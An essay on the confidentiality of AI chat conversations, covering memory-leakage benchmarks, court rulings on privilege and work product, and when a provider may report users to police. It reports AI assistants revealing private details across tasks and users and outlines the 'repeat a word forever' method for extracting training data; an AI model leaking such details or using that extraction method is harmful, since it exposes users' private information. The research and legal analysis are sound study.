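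These percentages include every detail that leaked at least once in many attempts, so they grow with use. They don't mean that a quarter of GPT-5's messages contained a leak. After one task, GPT-5 had revealed 0.1% of the details inappropriately. After 40 tasks, it had revealed 9.6%, and the figure reached 25.1% only when it repeated every task five times. Mara needs her assistant to be discreet every time it writes to her partner, and the risk of a leak adds up even when each message is fairly safe. If a detail has a 5% chance of slipping out each time, the chance that it slips out at least once in five messages is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

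Telling the models to be careful did not solve the problem, because they tended to share either everything or nothing. They could usually identify which area of someone's life was relevant, but not which details within it. Mara's role in the firm and her plan to leave it belong to the same area, so a model may fail to separate them.

One weakness of the benchmark is that GPT-5 decided which details were inappropriate, although Mireshghallah and colleagues kept only the labels it gave consistently when playing three people with different attitudes to privacy. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) adds that many labels are missing from the released data, which makes the results hard to reproduce, and that some memories make little sense on their own. The models are also more than a year old, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to today's assistants. The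 finding that leaks accumulate with use will probably hold for longer.

### Secrets that nobody typed

A provider can try to keep sensitive facts out of memory, as Anthropic does by default with health. This works only if a fact is recognisably sensitive when it arrives. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where it isn't. A user asks an assistant to note the date of an appointment and, in another session, mentions the code for booking it. Later, a public directory shows that the code stands for a counselling programme at a particular clinic. Each note is harmless alone, but together they reveal where the user is going and why. The assistant might then mention the counselling in a packing list.

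They invented 288 cases of this kind and ran them through six memory systems. The model that wrote the replies had instructions not to volunteer private facts that the task did not need. It still stated the complete secret in at least two of three attempts in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, depending on the memory system. That figure rose to 22.9% when the model could read the full history instead of selected notes, and was zero when it had no history.

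The main test used a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, which completed only about a fifth of the tasks at best. A stronger model might be more discreet, but it might also be better at putting the clues together. A filter that removed the word "diagnosis" would miss the clues in Mara's case, which could be a recurring hospital appointment, a question about selling a share in a firm, and a request for a short notice period.

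### One assistant for the whole firm

The risk is greater if Mara and her partner share an assistant through the firm's account. *GateMem* (2026) tests assistants with a memory that several people add to and query. It contains 2,218 test questions and 91 long, invented histories set in hospitals, offices, schools and households. The assistant is told who is asking and what the access rules are. It has to answer people who are entitled to the information, refuse those who aren't, and stop using facts that someone has asked it to forget.

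None of the methods did all three well. Giving the model the full history usually produced the best overall results but was expensive, while cheaper systems that retrieved selected notes still revealed forbidden or deleted information. This seems to conflict with Yang and colleagues' finding that the full history leaked most. The results probably differ because *GateMem* states the rules about who may know what, and a model that sees everything can apply them better. In Yang and colleagues' test, nobody had identified the secret as something to protect, so seeing everything only made it easier to work out.

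*GateMem* also tests forgetting only by checking what the assistant says. If Mara told a shared assistant to forget her plan to leave, the assistant might pass the test by never mentioning the plan again, even if the text stayed in a database that her partner could open as administrator.

Information that is relevant to the task is the hardest to protect. *PiSAs* (2026), another test of systems with several users, found that these systems had much more trouble withholding inappropriate details that looked relevant than personal details that were plainly unrelated. Many of the leaks to the wrong user involved information that was appropriate for the task but not for that person. If Mara's partner asked the firm's assistant to plan next year's staffing, it might leave out Mara's illness as irrelevant, but her plan to leave would be the most useful fact it had.

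*CI-Work* simulates office tasks that require an AI agent to look things up in a company's internal records. The models broke privacy norms in 15.8% to 50.9% of cases, and here too, those that did the tasks better often broke the norms more. A firm that chooses its assistant by how much work it gets done may therefore choose a less discreet one.

*Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that harmless-looking extra training can damage a model's judgment about what to share. A model trained further to be helpful might bring up an inheritance dispute from memory while filling in a visa application. An operator that adapts a provider's model for contract work would therefore have to retest the adapted model's discretion, even if the original had passed.

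All these tests involve memory that someone chose to connect. They do not show that facts pass between separate accounts, so they do not undermine the case for letting the AI help Mara's partner from his own account. But they do show that the provider should not rely on a model's discretion once it can read her notes. Keeping the notes out of any session he can use would be safer. If two people must share an assistant, each should have a private memory that the software never loads for the other.

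### Training text and exposed chats

Information could also cross between separate accounts through training. In the best-known demonstration, from 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues got ChatGPT to output passages of its training data by asking it to repeat a single word forever. For about $200, they recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages, some of which contained people's contact details.

Those passages came mostly from the public web, and models reproduce text more readily if it appeared many times in their training data. Mara's chat would appear once, if at all. Her partner would also have to find a prompt that drew it out and then tell Mara's actual words from something the model had made up, so this is a poor way to spy on one person. The risk matters more to the provider, because it might train on millions of chats and many people might try to extract them.

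Ordinary software faults and confusing buttons have exposed chats more directly. In March 2023, a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations, and OpenAI took the service offline to fix it. ChatGPT names chats automatically, and a title like "Leaving partnership after diagnosis" would have revealed both the diagnosis and the plan to leave to Mara's partner.

In the summer of 2025, ChatGPT conversations began to appear in Google's search results. Users had created links to share them and ticked a box that made them discoverable, though some evidently hadn't understood what the box did. OpenAI removed the option. Soon afterwards, hundreds of thousands of shared conversations with Grok, xAI's assistant, also appeared in search results.

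If Mara had sent her accountant such a link so he could check the buyout terms, her partner might have found the whole chat by searching for their firm's name, without hacking anything or using an AI against her. A provider can prevent this by keeping shared chats out of search engines unless the user clearly opts in, and by showing the user exactly what a stranger would see before she creates the link.

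## When may a former user's words be disclosed?

Bugs and badly labelled buttons expose chats by accident. Courts, police and the company that runs the service can also expose them deliberately, sometimes with good reason. A court may demand the record, someone may be in danger, or the company may decide on its own to report what it has read. The company has little choice about obeying a valid court order, but it has to justify choosing to call the police.

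### Bradley Heppner's 31 documents

Bradley Heppner, an American financial executive, learned in 2025 that he was the target of a federal fraud investigation. He had lawyers, but on his own initiative he used Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence. In November, FBI agents arrested him and searched his home, where they seized about 31 documents recording these conversations. His lawyers argued that attorney-client privilege protected the documents from prosecutors.

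In *United States v. Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026), a federal judge in New York ruled on 10 February that attorney-client privilege did not protect a user's exchanges with an AI, and gave his reasons a week later. He knew of no earlier American case on the question. The privilege covers communications that are between a client and an attorney, kept confidential, and made to get legal advice. Rakoff found at least two of these three elements missing.

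Claude is not an attorney, and Rakoff thought this alone settled the question of privilege. He added, citing Robbins, that every recognised privilege requires "a trusting human relationship", which a user could not have with Claude.

Rakoff also found that the conversations were not confidential, citing Anthropic's privacy policy from February 2025. Under the policy, Anthropic collected users' inputs and Claude's replies, used them for training, and could disclose them to third parties, including regulators. It could disclose personal data in connection with disputes or litigation even without a subpoena. Rakoff concluded that Heppner could not reasonably have expected confidentiality, and that if he had typed in privileged information from his lawyers, he had given up the privilege by sharing it with Anthropic.

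Rakoff considered the purpose of the conversations a closer question, because Heppner's lawyers said he held them in order to talk to counsel. If the lawyers had told him to use Claude, Claude might have counted as something like a lawyer's agent. Since they had not, Rakoff asked only whether Heppner wanted legal advice from Claude itself. When prosecutors asked, Claude replied that it was not a lawyer and could not give formal legal advice. Heppner later shared the documents with his lawyers, but that did not make them privileged.

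Claude would not have been an attorney under any privacy policy, so the policy did not decide the case. A provider could still cite Rakoff's reasoning about the policy against another user who complained of a breach of confidence, but the reasoning seems too broad for that purpose. Email companies reserve similar rights, and lawyers still use email for confidential advice. A customer who accepts such a term has not agreed that the company may repeat their secrets to anyone it likes.

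Anthropic disclosed nothing in this case. The agents took the documents from Heppner's home, so even complete secrecy by the company would not have helped him. A duty of confidentiality binds whoever receives a secret, whereas a privilege can protect a communication wherever a copy is found.

### Why other courts protected AI chats

On the day Rakoff ruled, a federal court in Michigan reached the opposite result for Sohyon Warner, who was suing for employment discrimination without a lawyer. The defendants wanted Warner's records of using ChatGPT. According to Akin Gump's *Federal Courts Issue Diverging Rulings on the Use of Generative AI*, the court refused, calling generative AI programs "tools, not persons". The court warned that the demand would "nullify work-product protection in nearly every modern drafting environment".

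*Work product* is material that someone prepares for a lawsuit, and it is protected separately from attorney-client privilege. Other courts have since applied this protection to AI chats, as the table shows. The federal cases come from Crowell & Moring's *Crowell Tracker of Court Rulings on Legal Privilege and Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2026), and Jones Walker describes the two state cases.

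| Case | Date in 2026 | Who used the AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Heppner* (federal, New York) | 10 February | Criminal defendant with lawyers, acting on his own | No protection |
| *Warner v. Gilbarco* (federal, Michigan) | 10 February | Plaintiff without a lawyer | Protected |
| *Morgan v. V2X* (federal, Colorado) | 30 March | Plaintiff without a lawyer | Protected, except for the name of the AI tool |
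| *Tate Group v. Legacy* (Texas) | 3 June | Company executive | Protected |
| *Assini v. Hayward* (New York State) | 4 June | Party to a lawsuit | Judge cancelled a subpoena for the whole ChatGPT account |
| *Fontainebleau v. Boteach* (federal, Florida) | 21 October | Defendant | No blanket protection; the defendant may claim it document by document |

In the Texas case, an executive, Kris Tate, had used ChatGPT to think through a commercial dispute that had gone to court. Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026) explains that Judge Grant Dorfman read the conversations privately before deciding that a non-lawyer's chats can be work product under Texas rules. But Minerva26's *Your Protective Order Wasn't Written for ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Dorfman also ordered Tate to identify every document from the lawsuit that he had entered into ChatGPT,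 because a court order restricted the use of some of them.

Most of the difference between these rulings and *Heppner* comes from the type of protection. A client can lose attorney-client privilege by sharing the communication with almost any outsider, but work product normally loses its protection only if it reaches the opponent or is likely to, which the Colorado court thought "highly unlikely" for text stored by an AI provider. The federal rule for civil cases also covers material that a party prepares without a lawyer. *Heppner* was a criminal case, so Rakoff applied a doctrine developed by judges, and he held that its purpose is to protect lawyers' thinking. The criminal rule that covers a defendant's own documents limits what the defendant must hand over before trial, and agents had already seized Heppner's with a warrant.

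Courts still disagree about whether typing to an AI counts as telling a third party. Rakoff treated it that way, and the NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends him on the ground that the AI is a participant in the conversation. The Michigan court treated it more like using a word processor. The Michigan view protects users better in court, because someone who writes notes with a tool hasn't disclosed them to anyone. But it undermines the idea that the AI is a confidant, since nobody expects loyalty from a word processor. A user who wants both protection from opponents and a duty owed by the AI would need a different argument for each.

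None of these rulings would protect Mara's chat log. She wanted a contract for her firm and was not preparing for a lawsuit, so she could not claim work-product protection if her partner later sued her and demanded the log.

### How often this happens

For the Washington Post article *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*, Waldvogel and De Vynck (2026) reviewed public records and local news and found 12 court cases in two years that cited chatbot logs. More investigations probably use such logs, because police and litigants do not have to present everything they obtain.

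One of the 12 involved a teenager, R.K.C., who was suing social media companies for causing his addiction and mental health problems. The companies' lawyers put his private chats into the public record, including one in which he asked ChatGPT to explain something his father had said. In Missouri, police suspected a student, Ryan Schaefer, of damaging 17 cars, and he let them search his phone. They found that he had written to ChatGPT at around 3:47 a.m. on the night of the damage about smashing cars, and had later asked whether anyone could know it was him.

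Michael Price of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers says that chats often reach the police this way, because most people agree to a search when officers ask. A provider cannot protect these people by keeping their chats secret. Governments are also demanding more data from providers. OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts to governments in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier, though this is still a tiny share of its users.

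### Chats of people outside the lawsuit

Heppner and R.K.C. were parties to their own cases. But in the copyright lawsuits that the New York Times and others brought against OpenAI, judges have ruled on the chats of millions of people who have no part in the dispute.

In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs that it would otherwise have deleted, because they might show the chatbot reproducing the publishers' articles. For several months, when users deleted a chat, it disappeared from their screens but OpenAI had to keep a copy. The parties later agreed to end the arrangement, and from 26 September 2025 OpenAI no longer had to save newly deleted chats, though it still had to keep those it had already saved.

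Preserving a chat does not reveal it to anyone, but in November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million logs with users' identities removed. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025) objects to that order and to a second one giving the same logs to another group of plaintiffs. OpenAI wanted to hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026) reports that Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order for the full sample on 5 January 2026.

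In *Heppner*, Rakoff cited Stein's ruling for the view that users have no substantial privacy interest in conversations that they voluntarily disclose to a platform and that the platform keeps in the normal course of business. Whatever its merits in a dispute over evidence, this view poorly describes what people owe each other. Patients also talk to their doctors voluntarily, and doctors keep notes in the normal course of business, but doctors still owe them confidentiality.

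### Should AI conversations be privileged?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in 2025 that conversations with AI should have "the same level of protection" as those with doctors and lawyers. Society has decided that what people tell doctors and lawyers deserves special protection, he wrote, and people now take the same private concerns to AI.

Robbins replies that American courts have never recognised a privilege just because a kind of conversation is common or feels intimate. They look for a trusting human relationship, a listener with an enforceable duty of secrecy, a protected purpose such as getting legal advice, and a public benefit large enough to outweigh the loss of evidence. He finds none of these in AI chats. A tool doesn't gain a privilege by doing a professional's work, as when a calculator does an accountant's sums.

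He also expects practical problems. One chat may mix legal questions with recipes and office gossip, and courts would have to sort out which parts the privilege covered. Companies could paste awkward documents into a chatbot and then claim the conversation was secret. A confession typed into a chatbot would be protected, while the same confession in a paper diary would not. And the privilege might mainly protect providers, by hiding how their systems behave.

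Robbins wants legislatures to pass confidentiality laws for settings in which people predictably reveal sensitive things, such as mental health support. These laws would limit what providers collect, keep and reuse. They would also require audits and give users enforceable remedies. In an emergency, a provider could disclose a chat under a judge's supervision. In ordinary lawsuits, judges could read chats privately, black out parts of them or restrict who sees them.

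If lawmakers adopted Robbins's proposed statute, it would weaken part of his case against a privilege by creating the enforceable duty of secrecy that he says providers lack. His opponents could also point out that the US Supreme Court extended attorney-client privilege beyond death on evidence that Chief Justice Rehnquist called scant. Robbins could still rely on his argument about human relationships and on the fact that people already confide in chatbots without a privilege.

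The strongest argument for protection concerns people who cannot afford a lawyer. *Confidentiality of AI Conversations* (Vyas, 2026) cites figures showing that about 42% of civil cases filed in US federal district courts in 2021 involved someone without a lawyer. If one of these people asks ChatGPT how weak their case is, the other side's lawyer can question them under oath about whether they used AI, and then demand the chat. To resist, they would have to know about an objection called work product. Their opponent may have asked a lawyer the same question, and that conversation is protected.

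Even someone who knew to object might lose. The federal civil rule gives its strongest protection to the opinions and legal theories of a party's lawyer or other representative, but doesn't mention the party's own. Courts disagree about whether people representing themselves get the same protection. Vyas would give it to them and extend it to the AI's answers. As a fallback, Vyas would let judges exclude unfairly prejudicial chats from trial. Vyas considers this approach easier than stretching attorney-client privilege, though that may also be advisable. It is also more persuasive, because it doesn't depend on claiming that a chatbot is like a lawyer. However, it would not help Heppner, who had lawyers and could have asked them.

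These arguments differ in what they imply a provider morally owes its users. Robbins opposes a privilege but thinks providers should keep confidences, so a provider cannot cite his essay as permission to disclose chats. Vyas's argument is about fairness between opponents in court. It would apply even if users and their AI owed each other nothing, so it creates no duty for the provider. Altman's argument commits his own company to the most. If chats deserve a doctor's level of secrecy, OpenAI should also take on a doctor's duties, and few patients would accept a doctor who used their medical history to choose advertisements. If OpenAI had the privilege without those duties, it could still profit from logs that courts could not obtain.

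### Therapists, lawyers and people in danger

Even doctors and lawyers may sometimes reveal a secret to save a life. The best-known case began in the summer of 1969, when Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. He did not name Tatiana Tarasoff, but the psychologist could easily have identified her. Campus police detained Poddar at the psychologist's request but released him because he seemed rational, and he stopped coming to therapy. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family, and in October he killed her.

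In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist must take reasonable care to protect someone whom a patient seriously endangers. The duty applies if the therapist recognises the danger or should have recognised it by professional standards. The therapist might warn the victim, call the police or take other steps. Justice Tobriner wrote that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins". Justice Clark dissented, arguing that patients who feared exposure would avoid treatment or withhold information, which could lead to more violence. Many American states now require therapists to act in such cases, while others only allow it.

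Lawyers have more discretion. Model Rule 1.6 allows a lawyer to disclose a client's information "to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm" but does not require it, though some states do. The harm need not be immediate. In the official comments' example, a client has accidentally released toxic waste into a town's water supply, and people who drink it may fall ill years later. The lawyer should first try to persuade the client to act, if practicable, and should disclose no more than necessary. The same exception applies to former clients.

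Both rules are meant to prevent harm, so they do not let a lawyer or therapist report an old crime merely to help the police solve it.

### What OpenAI knew before Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself.

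OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account eight months before the school shooting in Canada. Its automated systems had flagged the account in June 2025 for "gun violence activity and planning", according to a lawsuit quoted in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). OpenAI has acknowledged that it considered telling the police but did not (*OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting*, Associated Press, 2026). Van Rootselaar opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT. OpenAI says it learned of that account only after the shooting.

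OpenAI said publicly that what it saw in June did not meet its standard for contacting the police, which requires "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". The quotation appears in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by Edelson PC, the law firm that represents many of the victims. OpenAI also told the Globe and Mail that reporting users too often could distress young people if officers arrived unannounced.

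The parents of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old who was critically injured in the shooting, sued in March. On 29 April, seven families sued in the United States, accusing OpenAI of failing to alert the police and of aiding the attack. According to a complaint described by Michigan Public (2026), a safety team had urged management to notify the authorities, but the company's leaders chose to deactivate the account instead. Thirty more people who were at the school sued on 2 September. They allege that public relations officials, including Chris Lehane, overruled the safety team. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, calls it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision. The courts have not yet decided who is right. Altman apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police.

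The shooting alone does not prove that the June 2025 decision was wrong, because people who look dangerous often harm nobody. But OpenAI's standard was stricter than the lawyers' rule in requiring an imminent risk, whereas a lawyer may act on a serious threat that is months away. Whether harm was "reasonably certain" at the time depends on what the reviewers read.

The ban is also hard to defend as a complete response. It did not make Van Rootselaar any less dangerous, and it cut off the account through which the company could see what she was planning. Similarly, a patient who talked about shooting people would be just as dangerous if his psychologist stopped seeing him because of it and told nobody.

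OpenAI fought to keep the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat logs sealed in the lawsuits. On 3 December 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected most of its request and ordered that the logs be released on 8 December, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI had cited Canadian privacy law and the police investigation, but neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy, and the province opposed it. OpenAI also had not shown that the Stored Communications Act, a US law against disclosing users' electronic communications, applied to ChatGPT. Much of the material was already public because the magazine Mother Jones had published parts of it that autumn.

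Corley noted that no person or body in British Columbia had asserted a privacy interest. Van Rootselaar was dead and could not assert one, though a lawyer she had confided in would still have had to keep her secrets. The plaintiffs asked the court to black out only certain passages of the logs. The company, which the logs might incriminate, wanted them sealed in full. Robbins sees this danger in a privilege, because a provider could invoke its users' privacy to hide its own conduct.

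The victims have a strong claim to read the logs, because they cannot otherwise show what OpenAI knew. But they could have read them under seal, so publishing the logs needs a further reason. Corley relied on the tradition of public access to court records. The passages she let the parties withhold for now concern weapons and explosives, so that restriction protects the public rather than the dead user's privacy.

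### When the provider calls the police

OpenAI's software scans conversations for signs of danger, and human reviewers read the ones it flags. If a reviewer finds an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, the company reports the user to the police. OpenAI would not tell Waldvogel and De Vynck how often it does this.

In May 2026, OpenAI told the FBI about Darren Zhou, a Florida man who had repeatedly described to ChatGPT since March how he would kill his former girlfriend. Police identified her and found that he had also been sending her anonymous messages. He pleaded guilty in August and received eight years' probation. OpenAI's report seems clearly justified because his plan was specific, he had returned to it for months, and the police could check it against what he was doing outside the chat.

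Most flagged conversations are probably much less clear. Rakoff cites an estimate that one AI platform has over 800 million users a week. Suppose that one in a million of them, or 800 people, is planning serious violence. Software that catches 90% of these people and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others would flag 720 dangerous users and about 800,000 harmless ones. Even if human reviewers then cleared 99.9% of the harmless users and none of the dangerous ones, the company would report about 800 harmless people along with the 720 dangerous ones.

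The numbers are invented, but any company that looks for something rare among so many people will have this problem. A lower threshold would catch more future attackers and send police to more novelists, angry teenagers and people with frightening thoughts they would never act on. OpenAI keeps the number of reports secret, so it is hard to judge how it has balanced these risks. Tim Marple, who worked on its investigations team in 2024, told Bond that no independent authority oversees these systems, so the only people examining them are those who profit from them.

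A provider might also report a user when nobody is in danger. Suppose a reviewer checking chats for quality had come across Ryan Schaefer's questions about the damaged cars. A lawyer could not volunteer that information to the police, and a provider that invites people to confide in it should not either, even if its terms allow it and the cars' owners would want to know. If the police want such a chat, they can ask a court for it.

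### Conditions for breaking a confidence

The rules for therapists and lawyers suggest that a provider may break a confidence to protect someone if the conversation shows a serious danger to a person's life or health, a trained reviewer has read enough of it to rule out an innocent explanation, and disclosure is likely to help. The provider should first try gentler steps that might work in time, such as urging the user to get help, and should then reveal only what the police or the potential victim need.

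These conditions are in one respect harder to meet after the conversation ends. During a chat, the assistant can ask whether a violent passage is for a novel or whether the user has a particular person in mind. Afterwards a reviewer has only the text, and a threat typed in anger in March may mean nothing by November. The provider therefore needs stronger evidence in the record that the danger still exists, such as a date that has not passed or a plan the user kept returning to.

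The conditions for disclosure can also become easier to meet after a conversation ends, because most of the gentler options are gone. Nobody can calm down a user who has left or whose account the company has closed, so telling someone else may be the only protection remaining. Poddar was still a danger to Tarasoff after he stopped attending therapy. The degree of danger that justifies disclosure should stay the same, but a provider that bans someone for planning violence should decide then whether to warn anyone, since it may not get another chance to influence the person it banned.

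A court demand for a former user's words calls for more care because the user may not know about it. Under the comments to Rule 1.6, a lawyer ordered to disclose should raise every reasonable objection, unless the client agrees to disclosure, and should consult the client about an appeal if the objections fail. If the investigator looking into Mara's firm sends only a letter, the provider should refuse. If a court orders disclosure, the provider should tell Mara unless the law forbids it, so that she can object herself. If it cannot reach her, it should ask the court to let it hand over the passages about the contract and leave out her diagnosis.

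If there is no danger or court order, only Mara's consent could justify disclosing what she said. Therapists normally explain the limits of confidentiality at the first appointment. A provider should also tell users about its exceptions before they confide anything, so they can decide what to leave out.
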